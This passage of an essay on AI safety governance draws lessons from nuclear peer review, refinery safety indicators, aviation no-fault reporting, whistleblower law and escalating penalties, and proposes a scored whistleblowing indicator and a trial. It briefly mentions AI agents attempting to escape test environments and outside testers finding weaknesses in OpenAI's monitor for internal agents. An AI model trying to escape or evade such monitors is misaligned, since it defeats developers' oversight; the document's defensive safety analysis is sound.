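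The terms had nonetheless improved. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an earlier and much lighter review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though Anthropic removed nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the newer arrangement as employee-like access and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company.

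All of this depends on Anthropic's consent, so it offers little protection against a developer that prefers not to be reviewed. To remedy this, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give full reports to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, while the public gets a shorter version. They also suggest that auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do.

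### Peer ratings among nuclear plants

American nuclear companies have rated one another for more than forty years. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experts from other companies visits each plant and grades it from 1 (best) to 4, but INPO does not publish the grades.

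INPO's system for grading nuclear plants relies on embarrassment within a small group. Its president, Jim Ellis, told a US commission in 2010 that chief executives personally receive the "sometimes painful" feedback, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes the annual meeting of chief executives, where the head of INPO showed the room every company's latest grade, by name. Executives had to face colleagues who ran the same kind of plant, and whose opinions were harder to dismiss than a journalist's.

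Peer review is aimed at companies that meet the rules and stop there. Ellis called the distinction between promoting excellence and promoting compliance fundamental to INPO's work. Reviewers who run plants themselves are also hard to fool with paperwork, and they take good ideas back to their own plants. Pennsylvania's surgeons improved in a similar way once they learned something new about their own results.

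The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also requires its members to join INPO, as *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) explains, and INPO's grades affect what a plant pays for insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs both organisations with its power to revoke a plant's licence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but notes the argument that a constant threat of tougher regulation is crucial to keeping it effective.

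The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the threat of regulatory action matters alongside peer pressure. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. The plant kept running until March 1987, when the NRC used its legal power to shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a damning assessment, and the company's two top executives left.

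INPO's own president reported large improvements at American reactors. In the 1980s, a typical reactor produced about 63 percent of its maximum possible power in a year and shut down automatically about seven times. By 2010, it produced 91 percent and usually had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. But no similar American plants went without peer review, so nobody can separate INPO's contribution from the effects of stricter regulation, new equipment and the financial incentive to run reactors more of the time.

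The main objection to INPO's grades for nuclear plants is that they are secret. People who live near a plant bear much of the risk but can't see its grade. Private reviews among colleagues can also become too friendly, as Boeing's relationship with the FAA did. INPO's defence is that plant staff speak more freely when their admissions won't appear in a newspaper. Evidence from health care supports both points. Heart centres in New England improved by sharing data privately, while hospital managers in Wisconsin did more to improve care when the public could see their hospitals' ratings. One compromise would be to give every grade to the regulator and publish only how many plants received each one.

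The commentator Devanney calls INPO bloated and obsessed with paperwork, and says a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. If he is right, peer review can also produce ritual compliance.

Nuclear companies founded INPO partly to protect their shared reputation, and AI developers have the same motive. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which argued that an industry's reputation may "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". But nuclear companies mostly served separate regions, so their engineers could show visitors from other plants how something worked without losing customers. Anthropic would not want OpenAI's engineers reading its training records, and the redactions in METR's report suggest how much Anthropic would hide from them. A peer-rating body for AI would probably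 need reviewers who work for no developer, so it would lose some of the expertise of peer reviewers and some of the embarrassment of being judged by them.

### Early warnings of rare disasters

Nuclear reviewers inspect equipment and working habits because they can't wait for meltdowns to show which plants are unsafe. The oil company BP judged safety at its Texas City refinery largely by personal injury rates, which were a poor measure of the risk of an explosion like the one that killed 15 workers there in 2005.

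On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The refinery's recorded injury rate the year before had been well below the industry average. That rate mostly reflects accidents such as falls and cuts. A faulty tower alarm doesn't raise it until workers need the alarm, so a manager could improve the injury rate for years while the equipment became more dangerous.

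BP had not fully learned this lesson five years later. The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP and Transocean had again focused on worker injuries before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, and one of its investigators described an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City (Insurance Journal, 2012).

In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute issued a standard with four tiers of safety indicators. The top two count leaks and fires, and companies report them publicly. The third covers occasions when a safety system had to activate, and the fourth covers matters such as overdue inspections. Companies use the lower two tiers mainly for their own management. This division seems sensible, because early warnings are easy to suppress when they bring bad publicity.

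An AI developer could collect similar information.

| | Oil refinery | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A large leak catches fire | An agent breaks into another company's systems |
| Narrow escape | A relief valve opens in time | A monitor blocks an agent that tries to leave its test environment |
| Weakened defence | An alarm is overdue for inspection | A team runs a safety test with a tool switched off, or leaves a known flaw unfixed after its deadline |

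Early warnings are also easier to interpret statistically. Suppose one in 200 attempted escapes succeeds. A company with 400 attempts in a year expects two successful escapes, and if it halves the attempts, it expects one. The fall from 400 attempts to 200 is very unlikely to be luck, but a drop from two escapes to one could easily be, so it wouldn't show whether the company had become safer.

A fall in recorded attempts could mean that staff had stopped recording them. Testing the defences directly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, but the company must be willing to let outsiders look for weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected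 systems in use, though METR has not verified this.

### Reporting without blame

Most near misses become known only if someone admits to them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn other airlines.

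The US government opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA later finds that she broke a rule. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. Pilots didn't trust the FAA with reports of their own mistakes because it can take away their licences, so NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports.

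The system protects the norm of honest reporting, which English hospital targets seem to have damaged, but it lets some careless people escape punishment. It also can't measure safety, since a rise in reports may mean either more mistakes or more honesty. For the same reason, a scorecard should never lower a company's grade because its staff report more problems.

Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault reporting system for AI, modelled on the one in aviation. Reports would be harder to keep anonymous in AI because there are so few developers. A detailed account of an agent escaping from a test could identify one of only a handful of companies, whereas thousands of flight crews might have made a given mistake. The system's operator could wait several months and combine similar cases before publishing, although other developers might need the warning sooner. The operator should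 also have no role in grading or fining companies.

### Protection for people who object

A no-blame system helps little when managers know about a hazard and want to hide it. Whistleblower laws are meant for these cases, but they have gaps. The main protections in California's SB 53 cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a dangerous test result may have to rely on more general employment law.

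The California law makes it easier for the staff it covers to prove retaliation. An employee first has to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even if she had not made the report. A vague reference to breached policies would probably not be enough.

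Companies object that staff could use such laws to disclose trade secrets or contest ordinary dismissals. A greater weakness for safety culture is that a court can compensate an engineer years later but can't make her manager listen before the launch. Barkett and colleagues suggest that a company should record every safety objection, answer it in writing, and pass it to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to release. Kroll and colleagues go further and recommend incentives for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what could go wrong. Given the experiments on rewards, protecting such people's careers and giving them time to investigate seems safer than paying them per objection, which would encourage trivial ones.

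The European Union's code of practice is meant to influence the culture behind these procedures. Its Measure 8.3 gives examples of a healthy risk culture, some of which are hard to fake with a document. Staff should report in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and they should use internal reporting channels and see the company act on what they report. The code presents these as signs of success, so a company can't meet them just by completing a checklist. But a regulator would struggle to fine a company for a mediocre survey result.

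### Penalties that escalate

The measures so far work best with companies that want to be safe. For the others, the usual starting point is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They argue that punishing every company destroys the goodwill of the responsible ones, but that the rest will exploit a regulator who only persuades. They therefore recommend starting with advice and warnings, moving to fines, prosecution and finally the loss of a licence if a company doesn't respond, and becoming milder again when it improves.

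They picture this as a pyramid, with most cases settled by the mild measures at the bottom because everyone knows about the severe penalties at the top. The opposite happened in Haifa, where parents learned from the fine that a small payment was the worst they had to fear.

Some evidence suggests that inspectors' manner affects compliance. In *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994), Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite followed Australian nursing homes for about two years. Compliance improved at homes whose inspectors believed in expressing clear disapproval while treating managers with respect. It fell at homes whose inspectors believed in shaming without that respect, and fell somewhat less where inspectors were simply tolerant. Inspectors were not randomly assigned, and nursing homes are far smaller than AI developers. The study is still more relevant here than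 most laboratory work because it studied real organisations that could lose public trust and money.

The legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black object in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that climbing the pyramid step by step is a mistake when the first offence could be catastrophic. A warning letter is an adequate first response to a late report, but not to an AI model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The first response should therefore depend on the possible harm as well as on the company's record.

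Penalties at the top must also be large enough to deter violations. Suppose a company with revenue of $20 billion a year would gain $30 million by releasing a model before finishing a safety test, and has a 1 in 10 chance of being caught. California's maximum fine of $1 million makes the expected penalty $100,000, so a company that cares only about money will release the model. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue, which here would be $600 million. The expected penalty is then $60 million, so the same company will finish the test.

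Heavy penalties can also pressure staff at conscientious companies to find nothing dangerous, as Karnofsky described at Anthropic. A regulator can reduce this pressure by penalising concealment and reckless releases much more heavily than bad test results. A company that found and reported a dangerous capability would then have to add safeguards, but would not be fined for finding it.

xAI got an F for governance, and there is little evidence that it has a safety culture a fine could damage. Treating it leniently would therefore protect very little, and could weaken norms at other companies, because staff at a careful company will find it harder to justify a delay for testing if a careless rival skips the same test without consequences.

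### Redesigning the whistleblowing indicator

The Future of Life Institute scores the text of each company's whistleblowing policy in detail, so a company can raise that score by hiring a good lawyer to rewrite the policy. The indicator could instead give 2 points out of 10 for the policy and 8 for what happens to people who raise concerns.

Four of those eight points would depend on how the company handled ten safety concerns from the past year. An auditor would select some from the company's records and some from confidential interviews, since the records omit concerns that people were afraid to file. For each concern, she would check whether someone with the power to delay a release had given a reasoned answer before the release. The other four points would come from an anonymous survey, run by an outside body, that asks safety and engineering staff whether they could raise a serious concern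 without fear.

Here are possible results for the two imagined companies, Harrow and Pell.

| | Maximum | Harrow | Pell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | 2 | Full marks: 2.0 | None: 0 |
| Concerns properly answered | 4 | 3 of 10: 1.2 | 8 of 10: 3.2 |
| Staff who could speak without fear | 4 | 30%: 1.2 | 85%: 3.4 |
| Total | 10 | 4.4 | 6.6 |

Harrow can't raise its total by improving its policy further, so it has to answer more concerns or persuade its staff that speaking up is safe. Pell still has a good reason to write a policy, because that would raise its total to 8.6.

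A grader should publish the indicator's weaknesses along with it. Ten cases is a small sample, and a company that properly answers half of all concerns would get eight or more right in about 5 percent of such samples by luck. Surveys can mislead because the staff who don't reply may be the most frightened. If 30 of 40 staff reply and 21 of them say they could speak freely, the result is the 70 percent that the institute describes as good practice. But depending on what the other ten think, the true share could be anywhere from 53 to 78 percent.

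Managers might also press staff to give flattering survey answers once a grade depends on them. The outside body could reduce this by withholding results for individual teams and asking in the survey whether anyone had tried to influence the answers. The auditor's interviews provide another check. If nearly everyone at a company claims to feel safe objecting but few can recall an objection that succeeded, the auditor should spend more time there.

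Measuring this indicator would take far more work than reading a policy. It would require roughly the same access as a level 2 audit, which the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would have to grant. The institute could start with companies that volunteer and mark the others "not verified" instead of guessing their scores.

### Testing whether scoring does harm

Even a well-designed indicator might weaken motivation, and researchers could test this with a trial. The most practical trial would take place inside companies, where scores can reach staff through their managers and where the earlier evidence suggests the risk is greatest.

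Suppose several developers together provide 48 teams that work on models or their safety. Researchers randomly divide the teams into four groups of twelve and follow them for eight quarters. While a group is being scored, each of its teams receives a quarterly grade on a fixed list of indicators, and the team's director sees the grade.

| Group | Before scoring | Scored | After scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
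| A | Quarters 1–2 | 3–5 | 6–8 |
| B | Quarters 1–3 | 4–6 | 7–8 |
| C | Quarters 1–4 | 5–7 | 8 |
| D | All eight quarters | Never | – |

The groups start at different times, so a scandal or a rival's launch in one quarter would affect both scored and unscored teams. Group D shows how norms would have developed without any scoring. The same comparison revealed the hidden loss among the students in St. Gallen.

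The trial also needs a safety task that no indicator covers. Each quarter, researchers could plant one harmless flaw in each team's working material, such as a test log showing that a tool was switched off. They would record whether anyone reported it within a week and remove it before it could affect a real decision. Many companies already send staff fake phishing emails for a similar purpose. Staff would agree in advance to occasional tests, but wouldn't know when they would happen or what they would involve.

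An outside university would survey the same people anonymously every quarter, using codes the company never sees. The questions should be about specific events, such as whether someone had noticed a problem in the past month and said nothing, because general opinions are less useful. METR (2026) judged in May that an Anthropic survey of how staff used AI models was weak evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

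If scored teams report fewer planted flaws but their reporting recovers as soon as scoring ends, effort substitution is a more likely explanation than crowding out. If they still report fewer flaws than group D after scoring ends and also say they feel less responsible for safety, that would be good evidence of crowding out. If scoring instead raises reporting, its defenders would have their first direct evidence that it strengthens a norm.

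The trial could detect only fairly large effects. If unscored teams report 60 percent of the flaws and every observation is independent, the trial would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 44 percent during scoring, or to 41 percent afterwards. Results from the same team won't be independent, which reduces precision, though comparing each team with its own past would recover some of it. Teams may also become more alert as they learn what planted flaws look like, but group D would learn too.

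Developers may refuse because they fear that a bad result will end up in court or in a newspaper. The researchers could agree to publish only combined results, which would be enough to answer the question.

Public grades need a separate study, because a newspaper headline may affect people differently from a private score. The Future of Life Institute could list perhaps twenty developers it doesn't yet grade, survey their staff, and then add the companies to its index in random order over two or three years. Twenty companies are too few to detect a small effect, and companies outside the top ten may have weaker safety norms than Anthropic. The institute will have to choose an order anyway, so choosing it at random would add almost no work.
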